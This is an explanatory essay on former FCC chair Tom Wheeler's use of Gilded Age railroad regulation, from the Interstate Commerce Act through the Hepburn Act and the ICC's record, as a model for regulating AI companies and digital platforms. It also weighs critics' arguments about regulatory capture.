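# Tom Wheeler's Gilded Age and railroad analogies for regulating AI

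## What was the Gilded Age, and how did the United States come to regulate its railroads?

Tom Wheeler is an American businessman and author who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that oversees broadcasting and telecommunications, from November 2013 to January 2017. He had earlier represented companies that the FCC regulates, including as president of the cable television trade association from 1979 to 1984 and of its wireless counterpart, CTIA, from 1992 to 2004, according to the Wireless History Foundation's *Tom Wheeler*. He is now a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, and Brookings' *Tom Wheeler* lists his books on Lincoln's use of the telegraph, the history of networks since the printing press, and the "Digital Gilded Age". *Old Concepts for New Concerns*, an essay for the History News Network, summarizes Wheeler's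 central claim that new technology outruns existing rules, so the companies that own it make their own rules until the public, through its elected representatives, takes back that job. He draws his evidence largely from how the United States responded to railroads and industrial monopolies between 1887 and 1914.

The Gilded Age is the period of rapid American industrial growth after the Civil War. The name comes from an 1873 novel by Mark Twain and Charles Dudley Warner, and Wheeler extends the period to about 1905. The Gilded Age overlaps with the Progressive Era, the years of reform from roughly the 1890s to the 1910s, when Congress passed or strengthened most of the laws Wheeler cites.

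Railroads made much of that growth possible. In *From Gutenberg to Google*, a 2019 talk at the Carnegie Council, Wheeler said that two blacksmiths in a farm town needed about 118 hours to make a plow. A factory with 52 workers, each doing a small part of the job, needed under four hours. The railroad brought in the raw materials and carried the finished plows out to the farms. The blacksmiths lost their trade, and farmers, who now got their plows from the factory, came to depend on the railroad.

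### Why a short trip could cost more than a long one

How much that dependence cost a farmer varied with the farm's location. Railroads competed for traffic between big cities, but there was usually no competition on short hauls, as the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* explains, and many places had only one line.

Railroad managers in the 1880s argued that their industry was a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower cost than two, because so much of the cost lies in land and track that somebody must pay for before the first train runs. Companies sometimes built competing lines anyway. A historian of the Gilded Age, writing in The Conversation, describes two railroads that built west across Kansas in 1886 for roughly 200 miles, on tracks about two miles apart. After competing like this, rivals would form a "pool", an agreement to divide the traffic and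 set common rates. Opponents of the railroads denied that the monopolies were natural, pointing to the land grants, loans and powers of compulsory purchase that governments had given the companies.

Whatever its origin, the lack of competition let a railroad charge different customers different prices for much the same service. In a hypothetical example, a line runs 300 miles from River City to a seaport, passing through the farm town of Midway, 100 miles from the port. Steamboats also serve River City, but Midway has no river and no second railroad.

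| Invented figures, per 100 lb of grain | Midway farmer | River City merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the port | 100 miles | 300 miles |
| Cheapest alternative to the train | 35 cents (wagon) | 21 cents (steamboat) |
| Railroad's rate | 30 cents | 20 cents |
| Extra cost to the railroad of carrying the load | 6 cents | 12 cents |
| Left over for track, debt and profit | 24 cents | 8 cents |

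On a carload of 30,000 pounds, the farmer pays $90 and the merchant $60, although the merchant's grain travels three times as far and passes through Midway on the way. The railroad sets each rate just below what the customer would otherwise pay, and distance hardly affects it. The merchant's rate still contributes 8 cents toward the cost of the track, which the railroad would lose if it raised the River City rate to 30 cents and the steamboats took the traffic. This is a real defense of the practice, and it later mattered in court. But the farmer still pays the most toward the line and sees business move to River City.

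Railroads used rebates to charge customers in the same town different rates. Suppose that a large grain dealer also ships from Midway. The printed rate is 30 cents for everyone, but the railroad secretly refunds the dealer 10 cents in return for 100 carloads a year. The dealer saves $3,000 a year and can use it to outbid or undersell the farmer. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil obtained special rates and rebates because it could promise large shipments and supply its own tank cars. The railroads were sometimes the weaker party. The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Elkins Act* describes an overbuilt network in which many railroads disliked paying refunds, but big shippers could demand them and threaten to go elsewhere.

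A railroad could decide which businesses survived. In 1883 the Northern Pacific raised its rates for O.A. Dodge's lumber company in Idaho, which could then no longer compete with a rival reputedly owned by Northern Pacific executives and investors. Dodge could do little but ask whether they would like to buy the business.

### The Act of 1887

The states were the first to regulate railroads. In the 1870s the Grangers, a farmers' movement, influenced legislatures in the West and South to pass laws controlling railroad rates. The Supreme Court upheld state regulation in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about grain warehouses whose reasoning also applied to railroads. In the *Wabash* case of 1886, the Court struck down an Illinois law against charging more for short hauls than for long ones, because only Congress could regulate commerce between states. Most of the important traffic crossed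 state lines, so regulating it fell to Congress.

Congress answered with the Interstate Commerce Act, which became law on February 4, 1887 and made railroads the first federally regulated industry. The Act covered railroads as common carriers, businesses that must serve everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It required their charges to be "reasonable and just", as the common law already did. It went further than the common law on discrimination, banning rebates and any other device for charging two customers different prices for a like service, as well as undue preference for any person, place or type of traffic. A railroad could not charge more in total for a shorter haul than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". Companies had to print their rates, keep them at every depot for the public to read,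 and give ten days' notice before raising them.

Congress also banned pools to make railroads compete, but the law's rules on discrimination penalized the way they competed, by cutting prices where they had rivals and keeping them high where they had none. The National Archives says that the law's terms often contradicted one another.

The Act required railroads to exchange traffic with connecting lines on equal terms and to serve shippers, but it specified that they did not have to let competitors use their tracks or terminals. This limit bears on later arguments about access to networks.

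Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first federal regulatory commission, to enforce these rules. It had five members, no more than three from one party and none with a financial stake in a railroad. They could summon witnesses, demand a company's books, and order a railroad to stop breaking the law. But if the railroad ignored the order, the commission had to argue the case in federal court.

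### What the Supreme Court took away in 1897

In May 1894 the commission found that freight rates from Cincinnati and Chicago to eight southern cities were unreasonable. It listed the maximum rates the railroads could charge in future, such as 60 cents per 100 pounds for the highest class of goods from Cincinnati to Chattanooga. The railroads did not comply, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company*, decided in May 1897. The commission's lawyer argued that nobody can decide that a rate is unreasonable without some idea of what a reasonable one would be, and that a commission that could only tell a railroad to be reasonable would be delivering "a moral lecture".

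The Court disagreed, holding that the ICC's power was "to execute and enforce, not to legislate". Judging whether a past rate was reasonable was a judicial act, but setting a future rate was a legislative one, and Congress had never given the ICC that power. The justices reviewed the statutes of many states and found that legislatures that wanted a commission to set rates had said so explicitly, which the 1887 Act did not.

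The second setback came in November, in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Railway Company*, which involved the same kind of pricing as the invented example above. Shipping cotton to the Atlantic ports cost 47 cents per 100 pounds from Troy, Alabama, but only 40 cents from Montgomery, which was farther away. On the Alabama Midland, the Montgomery cotton had to pass through Troy. Troy's board of trade complained in June 1892, and the commission ordered the railroads to stop this practice in August 1893. The railroads ignored the order. The commission lost in two lower courts and then in the Supreme Court, more than five years after the complaint.

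Montgomery had many more railroads than Troy. It also had a river open all year, so cotton could go by water to Mobile if rail rates rose. The Court decided that such competition could make the "circumstances and conditions" of the two hauls dissimilar, in which case the ban on charging more for the shorter haul did not apply. That makes economic sense, as the table suggests. But short-haul overcharging happened mainly because one end of the line had competition and the other did not, so the exception threatened to cover most of the cases the ban was meant to stop. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought that railroads could now build up favored towns at the expense of the rest, and that the decisions together went far to make the commission "a useless body for all practical purposes". The ban on rebates survived better, because a railroad could not use competition from a rival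 route to justify charging two shippers on its own line different prices for the same carriage.

### Elkins and Hepburn

Congress fixed the law in stages, and the railroads asked for the first fix. The Pennsylvania Railroad wanted to end rebates and championed the bill that became the Elkins Act, formally *An Act To further regulate commerce with foreign nations* (1903). The House passed it 250 to 6. The act made a railroad's published rate conclusively the legal rate and made any departure from it an offense. Shippers who took rebates became liable along with the railroads that gave them. Fines ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, but Congress abolished the prison terms in earlier law. The act did not let the ICC decide what the published rate should be.

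After a run of rate increases had angered shippers and passengers, the Hepburn Act of June 29, 1906, formally *An Act To amend an Act entitled "An Act to regulate commerce"* (1906), gave the commission the power to set maximum future rates, which the Court had said in 1897 it did not have. The commission could use this power only after a complaint and a full hearing. Its orders took effect after at least 30 days and could last up to two years, unless the commission or a court suspended them. A railroad that knowingly disobeyed owed $5,000 for each offense, and each further day counted as another offense. Railroads could no longer ignore an order until the commission sued them, as they could under the old law, but had to obey it or go to court themselves.

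The railroads still proposed their own rates, and the commission could set a maximum but not a minimum. President Theodore Roosevelt, who backed the bill, saw regulation as a middle way between unrestrained competition and government ownership, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Hepburn Act*. Government ownership was a serious prospect at the time, since the Populist party had called for nationalizing the railroads.

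Other parts of the Hepburn Act are closer than the rate power to present disputes about technology companies. Congress made interstate oil pipelines common carriers. It let the commission dictate how railroads kept their accounts and inspect those accounts at any time. To keep railroads from competing with their own customers, it also barred them, from May 1908, from carrying across state lines most goods they had produced or had an interest in, except what they needed for their own operations. Congress exempted timber, so the clause would not have helped a lumber dealer like Dodge.

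Wheeler's essay dates the ICC's power over rates to 1905, a year early, and credits the same law with requiring railroads to haul freight without discrimination. The Act of 1887 already imposed that duty. In 1906, the commission gained the power to set a specific fair rate and enforce it. Troy's grievance was not addressed until June 1910. Fetter's *The Interstate Commerce Act Continued* records that Congress then removed the words "similar circumstances and conditions", on which Troy had lost, from the short-haul rule.

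### Breaking up a company is another matter

Besides these laws, Congress created antitrust law, which Wheeler also draws on. The Sherman Act of July 2, 1890, little more than a page long, prohibits contracts in restraint of trade and makes it a crime to monopolize, in any industry. Congress left the federal courts to apply it. *Antitrust and Regulation* (Carlton and Picker, 2014) suggests why railroads got a commission when the rest of the economy got judges. The parts of a network have to fit together, so conflicting decisions about a railroad do more damage than two courts disagreeing about a local sugar refiner. If one authority approves a track gauge of five feet and another approves four feet six inches, trains cannot run through, and inconsistent rates can leave a line unable to cover its fixed costs.

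The Interstate Commerce Commission supervised railroads continuously, hearing complaints, examining their accounts and, after 1906, setting maximum rates. In an antitrust case, by contrast, a court decides whether a company has broken the law, and may order it to change its conduct or split it up. In the *Northern Securities* case of 1904, the Supreme Court upheld the dissolution of a holding company that had put two competing northwestern railroads under common control. The decision kept the railroads separate but did not set their rates.

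Standard Oil was both regulated and broken up. The Elkins Act banned the railroad rebates that had helped it grow, and the Hepburn Act required pipeline owners to carry other producers' oil. Neither law limited the company's size, but in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order under the Sherman Act that broke it into more than thirty firms.

In 1914 Congress blurred the line between the two approaches. The Clayton Act banned specific practices that the Sherman Act had left to judges, including price discrimination and buying a competitor's shares, where they might substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission Act created a permanent agency to act against unfair methods of competition across most of the economy. The agency was a commission like the ICC, but it enforced antitrust law and had no general power to set prices.

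Carlton and Picker argue that courts are good at forbidding things but poor at setting prices or making a company deal with its rivals, tasks that require detailed knowledge of an industry. Regulators have that knowledge, but they may end up serving the companies they oversee. The choice of remedy mattered in Troy, which already had two railroads, under separate names, that charged it the same rates. Splitting either railroad probably would not have lowered the cost of shipping the town's cotton. Troy needed someone with the power to set its rates, and in 1897 nobody in Washington had that power.

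## What does Wheeler take from the railroad age, and what does Wheeler leave behind?

Wheeler believes Washington now has a similar gap in regulating the internet. He made the case in the Annenberg Lecture at the University of Pennsylvania on November 15, 2018, and Brookings published part of the lecture. He said the Federal Trade Commission could usually act against platforms only after they had done harm, and that the FCC had given up its authority over internet providers in December 2017. He added AI to the argument the following year.

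In the lecture he divided the powerful companies of Theodore Roosevelt's day into those that built networks and those that used them. The digital economy has the same two kinds, with internet providers such as Comcast and Verizon in the first group and platforms such as Google and Facebook in the second. Railroads were "the first high-speed network", and the meatpacker Gustavus Swift used them to outcompete local butchers. In 1878 he developed a refrigerated railroad car, which let him slaughter cattle in bulk in Chicago and ship only the edible cuts, at costs the butchers could not match. Wheeler said Google did the same to local advertising more than a century later.

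Swift won by being cheaper, though, so his story illustrates upheaval more than abuse. Wheeler bases his case for regulation on two common-law duties. Under the duty to deal, a medieval innkeeper or ferryman had to accept all comers but could charge them. Under the duty of care, a business must try to foresee and reduce the harm it may cause.

Wheeler says the duty to deal requires networks to carry everyone's traffic without discrimination. The FCC imposed that rule on internet providers in February 2015, when he was chairman, by declaring them common carriers. The vote was 3 to 2, and his successors repealed the rule by the same margin. He says the same duty bars platforms from keeping competitors out by hoarding the personal data they collect. The duty of care would require platforms to think about privacy before they build a service, and to get users' consent before collecting their data.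 Wheeler did not think publishing a privacy policy was enough, and cited an estimate that the average American would need 76 eight-hour days to read the policies of the websites they visit.

Wheeler's duty to deal would require platforms to share with competitors the asset that gives the platforms their advantage. This goes further than the precedents. A ferryman had to carry passengers, but he did not have to lend his boat to a rival. The Interstate Commerce Act likewise let railroads keep competitors off their tracks. The history is also less settled than the lecture suggests. In a footnote to their 2020 report, *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S*, Wheeler and two former antitrust officials, Verveer and Kimmelman, acknowledge that scholars disagree about how the duty to serve developed.

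### From the internet to AI

In *History's message about regulating AI*, a 2019 Brookings paper, Wheeler argued that "AI" covers so many things that regulating the technology itself would be "like regulating the wind". In his view, legislators first have to say whether they are worried about weapons, jobs, privacy or competition. His model was the railroad laws, which in his account left "tracks and switches" alone and dealt with the effects of using them, such as rates and worker safety.

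Wheeler's rule about effects fairly describes the fight over rates, but the Hepburn Act also regulated how railroads ran their business, through its rules on bookkeeping and on hauling their own products. The rule is better read as advice on what regulators should target than as a full account of what Congress did.

The same paper describes data as the capital asset of the 21st century, as coal and iron were for industry. Wheeler thought a data monopoly would reach further than Rockefeller's in oil or Carnegie's in steel, which each controlled one sector. Companies that held the data would control both today's online markets and the main input to future AI.

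### Why Wheeler does not want the old rules back

In *Techlash* (2023), his book about what he calls the digital Gilded Age, Wheeler compares the two eras mostly on who makes the rules. His Brookings article *Big Tech won. Now what?* (2023), published alongside the book, pairs J. P. Morgan's remark that men who own property can do what they like with it with Mark Zuckerberg's "Move fast and break things". Wheeler sees the same message in both. But he has never proposed putting Google under the Interstate Commerce Act, and he says in the article that the "rigid and sclerotic" regulation of the industrial era cannot cope with the pace of technology.

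Speed is the reason Wheeler gives most often. The telephone took 125 years to connect a billion people, while Android phones reached a billion users in under six. The comparison is uneven, because Android phones could use existing mobile networks, whereas telephone companies had to string the wires. Still, a commission that takes years to decide a case will have trouble regulating a product that changes every few months. Troy's complaint took more than five years, but the railroads had stayed the same in that time.

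Wheeler also argues, in *How Our Last Gilded Age Can Help Us Thrive Today*, that digital assets behave differently from industrial ones. A ton of coal can be burned only once and by one owner, while many people can use the same data at almost no extra cost, and using it creates more data. He therefore rejects the popular phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which in his view encourages regulators to use industrial-era tools. The argument works well for data but less well for the chips and data centers that run AI, which are expensive, physical and unable to serve two customers with the same capacity at once. Wheeler has since made computing power one of his main concerns, so part of his own case is again about physical assets.

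In *The three challenges of AI regulation* (Brookings, June 2023), Wheeler adds that industrial machines replaced or extended human muscle, while AI replaces or extends human thought. He says that regulators who confuse the two will fall behind. He does not say which rules this difference would change, and his practical conclusion is again about speed.

Wheeler says the old regulation was rigid because Congress copied the management methods of the companies it was regulating. Those methods came from Frederick W. Taylor, an engineer who wanted managers to standardize every task and workers to follow the standard exactly. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, challenged this account on a podcast in May 2024. He objected that technology changed enormously between the late 19th century and 1960, perhaps more than it is changing now, and that the country still regulated it (Frazier, Rozenshtein and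 colleagues, 2024, *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*). Wheeler agreed that the change was great but said it came more slowly. Electricity, for example, took about 40 years to reach the shop floor.

The Taylor explanation fits the timing of railroad regulation poorly, because Taylor published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911, when the ICC was 24 years old. The Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates but did not standardize methods, so it is closer to the broad expectations Wheeler favors than to a Taylorist rulebook. His criticism fits the later, more detailed regulation of utilities better than it fits the law he most often cites.

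Wheeler also distrusts licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI development above a certain scale. Wheeler knows licensing well from the FCC, which licenses the airwaves, and he allows that it may have some role. But he compares a federal license to a moat around a castle, because a newcomer has to win over the licensing authority before it can compete for customers, and large companies have more influence with that authority.

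### How the new commission would work

Wheeler wants to replace these tools with what he calls agile regulation, in which an agency states what it expects of companies and revises those expectations as the technology changes. The 2020 report proposed a Digital Platform Agency to do this. A companion Brookings article, *The need for regulation of big tech beyond antitrust*, names the ICC first among its precedents and says that Congress has usually created a new body for a new technology, as it did later for broadcasting and aviation. Wheeler and his colleagues did not think antitrust law could do the job alone. They noted that the government filed its complaint against American Express in October 2010 and that the Supreme Court did not decide the case until June 2018.

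The 2023 article sets out the procedure. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI companies answer requests from their own applications faster than requests from competing ones. The agency announces that it will address the problem and sets a deadline. It then publishes a report with its evidence and possible remedies, which Wheeler calls the "prosecutor's brief". Experts from industry, civil society and government draft a code of conduct, which might limit the difference in speed and specify how companies must measure it. The agency approves or edits the draft line by line and can then enforce the code. An advisory group monitors the results and looks for new problems, and the cycle begins again.

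Wheeler takes the idea from technical standards, through which mobile phones advanced from the first generation to the fifth without an act of Congress for each. He also points to finance, where an industry body writes rules for brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission's oversight. The phone analogy is weaker when it comes to incentives. Phone companies all gain when phones work together, so they have a reason to agree on a standard, but a dominant company has no such reason to help write a code that weakens its position. The 2020 report addresses this by letting the agency act on its own if cooperation fails, so much depends on whether the agency is willing to do so.

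### One agency or every agency?

In the 2019 paper, Wheeler wrote that an industrial-era government could put regulation in a single purpose-built agency, but that AI would spread so widely that its oversight had to be "equally pervasive" at all levels of government. By 2023, he instead wanted "a focused expert agency".

Rozenshtein also pressed Wheeler on the need for a new agency. He said that AI is a general-purpose technology like the computer, and that the government has people who understand computers in every agency rather than a department of computers. Wheeler replied that the new agency would take on the broader questions and lend its experts to the other agencies. He thought the road-safety regulator could already deal with AI in cars, and the Food and Drug Administration with AI in medical implants.

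This largely removes the contradiction. The 2020 report had already said that the agency should not duplicate the work of existing regulators and that the Federal Trade Commission should keep its powers over antitrust and deception. Together, the texts describe a system in which specialized agencies handle AI in their own fields and a central agency handles market power and privacy. They leave the central agency's scope unclear. The agency proposed in 2020 would oversee the "consumer-facing" activities of the largest digital companies. That might exclude a chip designer or a cloud provider that sells to businesses, although Wheeler now regards chips and cloud computing as areas where a few companies can block competition.

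Wheeler's answers on two other points were less complete. Asked how the government could hire people whom Silicon Valley pays millions, he said it had to try, that attracting and paying them would take a special effort, and that a government program had managed to sequence the human genome. Rozenshtein also raised regulatory capture, noting that the licenses Altman proposed would have entrenched OpenAI and its partners. Wheeler recalled that when he was chairman, executives complained that tight rules stifled innovation. Three times he tried looser rules based on effects, and they complained of uncertainty. He concluded that they wanted no rules. He may be right, but that does not explain how an agency would stay independent while writing its codes with such companies.

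Reviewers of *Techlash* mostly accepted the historical parallel but doubted that much would come of it. Publishers Weekly's review (2023) found Wheeler persuasive on why technology executives cannot regulate themselves, but called his recommendations "somewhat unspecific". Library Journal thought the solutions complicated but feasible. Kirkus Reviews raised the sharpest doubt, saying that technology companies had spent billions on political protection and that neither party had a Roosevelt. The same review credits Roosevelt with establishing the regulatory system, but the ICC was already 14 years old when he took office.

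### From railroads to the Telecommunications Act

In 2026 Wheeler turned from the general case for an agency to who controls the inputs to AI. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from a speech to a European Parliament event on January 14, names three chokepoints: data, computing power and models. Three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. Closed models, which outsiders can use only on the owner's terms, account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to a study Wheeler cites, although open ones are often cheaper. He attributes this to lock-in. Once a developer has built an application around one company's model, switching to another is costly and risky. When OpenAI changed how outside programs connected to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced expensive rewrites.

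A few weeks later, Wheeler offered another precedent, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which he had enforced as FCC chairman. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), published on February 9, explains why he thinks it fits. Before 1996, the law treated telephone, cable and broadcasting as separate businesses. Once all three carried digital bits, cable lines could carry phone calls and phone lines could carry video. Congress let companies enter one another's markets rather than trying to guess which technology would win. In exchange, it made incumbents open their own markets, and it told the FCC to look for chokepoints, mainly the "last mile" connection to the customer.

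Wheeler describes AI as a stack of four layers, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models, and applications. A company that controls one layer can decide who gets to build on it. He expects the next struggle to be over applications, because competition is cutting the profit on models and their owners will look for better margins elsewhere. He says AT&T did the same, moving into local service when MCI and Sprint turned long-distance calls into a commodity.

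His framework has two steps, both under an independent expert agency:

1. Companies must make computing power, models and distribution available on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms, subject to limits for safety and national security.
2. The government then oversees the effects, through safety evaluations and audits, civil rights and consumer protection, and antitrust cases.

Wheeler had already used this order in early 2019. In Brookings' *A Democratic agenda for regulating tech*, he put open networks first and rules for the companies that use them second, citing Roosevelt's wish to keep "the great highways of commerce" open to all. In 2026 he goes further and says the second step is impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. Here Wheeler conflates two kinds of access. A startup needs to buy the use of a model at a fair price, while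 an inspector needs to examine it. Congress could give inspectors that right without changing anything for startups, much as the Hepburn Act let the ICC examine a railroad's books.

The first step may also draw the agency back into the work Wheeler wants to avoid. He says requiring access "is not micromanagement". But if a model company charges a competitor a very high price, someone has to decide what a fair price is, as the ICC's lawyer argued in 1897. The 1996 Act led to more than 100 FCC rulemakings and other actions, and Wheeler describes the agency as a referee in disputes over whether connection fees were "just and reasonable".

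Wheeler acknowledges that "scale won" in this precedent. AT&T, which the government had broken up in the 1980s, largely reassembled itself, and local cable operators merged into a couple of national companies. Wheeler concludes that competition policy needs constant vigilance. A skeptic could conclude from the same record that access rules do not stop an industry from consolidating.

### Windsurf and the railroad rule

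In May, Wheeler returned to railroads by name in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026). The article calls AI models essential infrastructure and proposes applying to them the non-discrimination rule that Congress applied to railroads, telegraphs and telephones. Asad Ramzanali directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and a Vanderbilt paper from January, *AI Neutrality* (2026), had already proposed a similar rule. Customers paid over $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before. The article names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant suppliers, and all three also sell applications that compete with their customers' products.

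The main example is Windsurf, a startup that makes a tool for writing software. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to the Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy the startup. An Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was about to join a rival. Under the proposed rule, a model company could not cut off a customer for competing with it, give that customer slower or worse service, or use the customer's data to copy its product.

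Anthropic's cutoff of Windsurf resembles the case of O.A. Dodge, the lumber dealer who competed with his railroad's insiders, because Anthropic sells its own coding tool and so competed with its customer. But Windsurf was also about to join a competing model company, and in that respect Anthropic was more like a railroad keeping a rival line off its tracks, which the Act of 1887 allowed. The harm from such a cutoff depends on how easily the customer can switch. A startup can go elsewhere if models are turning into commodities, as Wheeler wrote in February, but it is closer to the position of the Midway farmer if lock-in is as strong as he said in January.

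Ramzanali and Wheeler stop short of the strictest railroad rule. They say there is nothing wrong with model companies building applications as long as they do not use their position to hold others back, a condition Congress did not trust railroads to meet in 1906. For a current example they look to Europe, where the Digital Markets Act already forbids the largest platforms from favoring their own products, although the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI. In November Wheeler told an Irish business publication that "we have a lot to learn from the EU" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ex-US media regulator Tom Wheeler*).

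| | What Wheeler keeps from the railroad age | What Wheeler drops |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the rules | Effects, such as unfair terms and harm to the public | Detailed instructions on how to operate |
| Access | Equal terms for every customer | The 1906 ban on carrying one's own products |
| Institution | A new expert commission for a new technology | A single agency for every effect of that technology |
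| Rule-making | Rules that the government can enforce | Rules that officials write without the industry |
| Timing | Continuous supervision | Waiting for serious abuse before acting |

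## Did railroad regulation work as well as Wheeler's account suggests?

Wheeler keeps so much of the railroad model because he believes it worked. In *Rebalancing the public and private interest, a regulatory opportunity*, a guest article for the consultancy Strand Consult, he credits the ICC, the antitrust laws and product safety laws with protecting consumers and competition, and with "incredible growth in the economy and in those companies".

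The growth does not show that the rules helped. American industry was expanding rapidly before Congress regulated it, and Congress passed several kinds of law within a few decades, so no one can tell from the size of the economy what any one law did. The ICC's record is a better test, because the commission lasted 108 years and economists have studied its effects on freight rates and railroad profits.

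### The case against copying the ICC

In June 2019, Christine Wilson, then a Federal Trade Commissioner, gave a speech in London about proposals to regulate technology companies as railroads had been. In the speech, *Remembering Regulatory Misadventures*, Wilson (2019) argues that a ban on discrimination sounds simple but is very hard to apply, which is why Congress had to revise the ICC's powers in 1903, 1906, 1910 and 1920. She says the ICC ended up blocking price cuts to protect less efficient carriers, and that freight became much cheaper once Congress curbed the agency's powers. In an article for the Journal of Antitrust Enforcement, she accuses supporters of railroad-era rules of "amnesia" about the harm those rules did to consumers.

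The libertarian magazine Reason published a harsher criticism. Boehm (2024), in *Elizabeth Warren's Terrible Model for Tech Regulation*, says that the railroads quickly captured the ICC, which then helped entrench their cartel and slow the growth of trucking.

Wilson criticizes Senator Elizabeth Warren, the legal scholar Lina Khan and the Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank. Boehm criticizes a bill by Warren and Senator Lindsey Graham to create a digital commission. Neither is responding to Wheeler, but their arguments apply to him where he wants the same things, a new commission and a ban on discrimination. Wilson's criticism of the 1906 ban on railroads hauling their own products does not apply to Wheeler, who, unlike Warren and Khan, does not want to copy that ban for platforms. The Supreme Court read the ban so narrowly that it covered little except coal.

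### How a commission can protect an industry

Boehm is accusing the ICC of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1965 that the ICC had propped up the railroads' monopolies. In 1971 the economist George Stigler developed a general theory that producers use regulation to limit competition and raise their profits. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) calls Kolko's side the revisionists and contrasts their view with the traditional one, that the ICC protected shippers from the railroads.

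Railroads had reason to want regulation because their pools kept collapsing. According to The Conversation, Charles Francis Adams, the president of the Union Pacific, said his industry's way of doing business rested on "lying, cheating, and stealing".

A hypothetical example shows how a commission could help a railroad cartel. Two railroads each carry grain at a cost of 20 cents and agree to charge 30. Either can win a big shipper by secretly refunding 5 cents, and once both do so the agreement collapses. If the law bans rebates and makes railroads publish their rates, cutting prices becomes less attractive because a rival can see the cut and match it. If a commission then sets a minimum rate of 30 cents, neither railroad can cut at all. A newcomer with a cost of 15 cents could still undercut them both, but if it needs the commission's permission to operate, the government is enforcing the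 cartel.

In 1887 Congress enacted only two of the measures in the example, published rates and the ban on rebates, and it outlawed pools. The ICC gained power over minimum rates in 1920 and over entry into trucking in 1935. Most of the measures were therefore missing in the years Wheeler writes about.

### What investors expected in 1887

The railroads may still have expected to gain from the Act of 1887. Economists have tested this with share prices, which depend on the profits investors expect. If a law helps railroads, their shares should rise when investors learn it is coming.

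In *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, Prager (1989) found that the Act significantly raised railroad share prices, and that they fell when courts restricted the ICC in the 1890s. Both results support Kolko. The fall also casts doubt on a view Wheeler quotes in the 2018 lecture, published by Brookings that year as *Who makes the rules in the new Gilded Age*. The view, from the historian John Steele Gordon, is that railroad regulation before Roosevelt was "little more than political cover" for letting the companies do as they pleased. If regulation had been only that, investors would have had little reason to care when the courts weakened it.

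In Gilligan and his colleagues' explanation, both railroads and some shippers gained from the rule against charging more for a short haul than for a longer one. In the example from the first section, the railroad charged the Midway farmer 30 cents and the River City merchant 20. To obey the rule, it must lower the farmer's rate, raise the merchant's, or do both. Suppose River City's other carrier is not a steamboat line but a second railroad that also has a captive town along its route. Before the Act, either railroad could cut its River City rate without changing its captive town's rate. Under the rule, a cut in River City forces a cut in the captive town as well. Both railroads compete less fiercely for River City's traffic, so the rate there rises without any agreement between them. The farmer gains, the merchant loses, and the railroads gain if River City's higher rate brings in more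 than Midway's lower rate costs them.

To test this, Gilligan and colleagues examined monthly share returns from 1884 to 1888 for five regional groups of railroads and for a group of coal-mining companies, which shipped mainly over short hauls. After allowing for movements in the stock market and the economy, they looked for unusual gains in October and November 1886, when the *Wabash* decision made a federal law likely, and in April and May 1887, when the new ICC began interpreting the short-haul rule. Over both periods combined, the coal companies gained 15.8% and the railroads about 6% on average. The railroads that gained most were those with high returns on capital, which the economists took as a sign of captive customers. Railroads in regions with unstable cartels gained no more than the others, although they should have gained most if the law had mainly served to hold cartels together.

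This evidence favors a compromise over outright capture, but it is fragile. In a companion paper, *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice*, the same three economists found that the ICC's early rulings on short hauls took away some of the railroads' gains, whereas the 1987 paper had found gains in that period too. The method is also questionable. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined 20 major regulatory changes since 1887 and found that share prices were surprisingly poor at detecting their effects, because investors usually anticipated the changes.

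Other scholars have disputed Kolko's reading of the rates. Long-haul rates rose after 1887, which the revisionists took as a sign that the ICC was protecting a cartel. The economist Thomas Ulen replied in 1983 that strong, steady demand for freight could also have raised rates, by making it easier for the railroads to keep their private agreements.

The railroads did not control the ICC 25 years after 1887, whatever they had expected then. Mullin (2000), in *Railroad Revisionists Revisited*, studied the period from 1910 to 1917, when the ICC repeatedly refused to let railroads raise their rates even though their costs were rising. Several of these decisions pushed railroad shares down, and the shares jumped when the federal government took over the railroads in 1917. The commission that Roosevelt's reforms had created was plainly willing to hurt the industry. It is less certain that it served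 the public, because a railroad that cannot cover its costs will eventually neglect its track.

### From maximum rates to minimum rates

The Transportation Act of 1920 let the ICC set minimum rates, so that strong railroads could not undercut weak ones, and allowed railroads to form pools again if the commission approved. In 1935 Congress put interstate trucking under the ICC too. A trucking company now needed a certificate to cross state lines. According to the economic historian Thomas Gale Moore, whom Boehm cites, existing firms got certificates easily, while new ones found them very hard to get. Moore says the railroads had lobbied for this. Trucking was a poor candidate for such control, because a trucker needs no track and can start with one vehicle.

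Wilson describes two cases that show how the ICC used its powers. In the first, the Southern Railway had developed a more efficient grain car and wanted to cut its rates by 60%. The ICC held up the change while it investigated, then allowed a cut of only 53.5% because it thought the full cut would take too much business from barges. For a shipment that had cost $10, the railroad wanted to charge $4.00 and the ICC approved $4.65. The Supreme Court sided with the railroad, but by then customers had paid the higher rate for four years.

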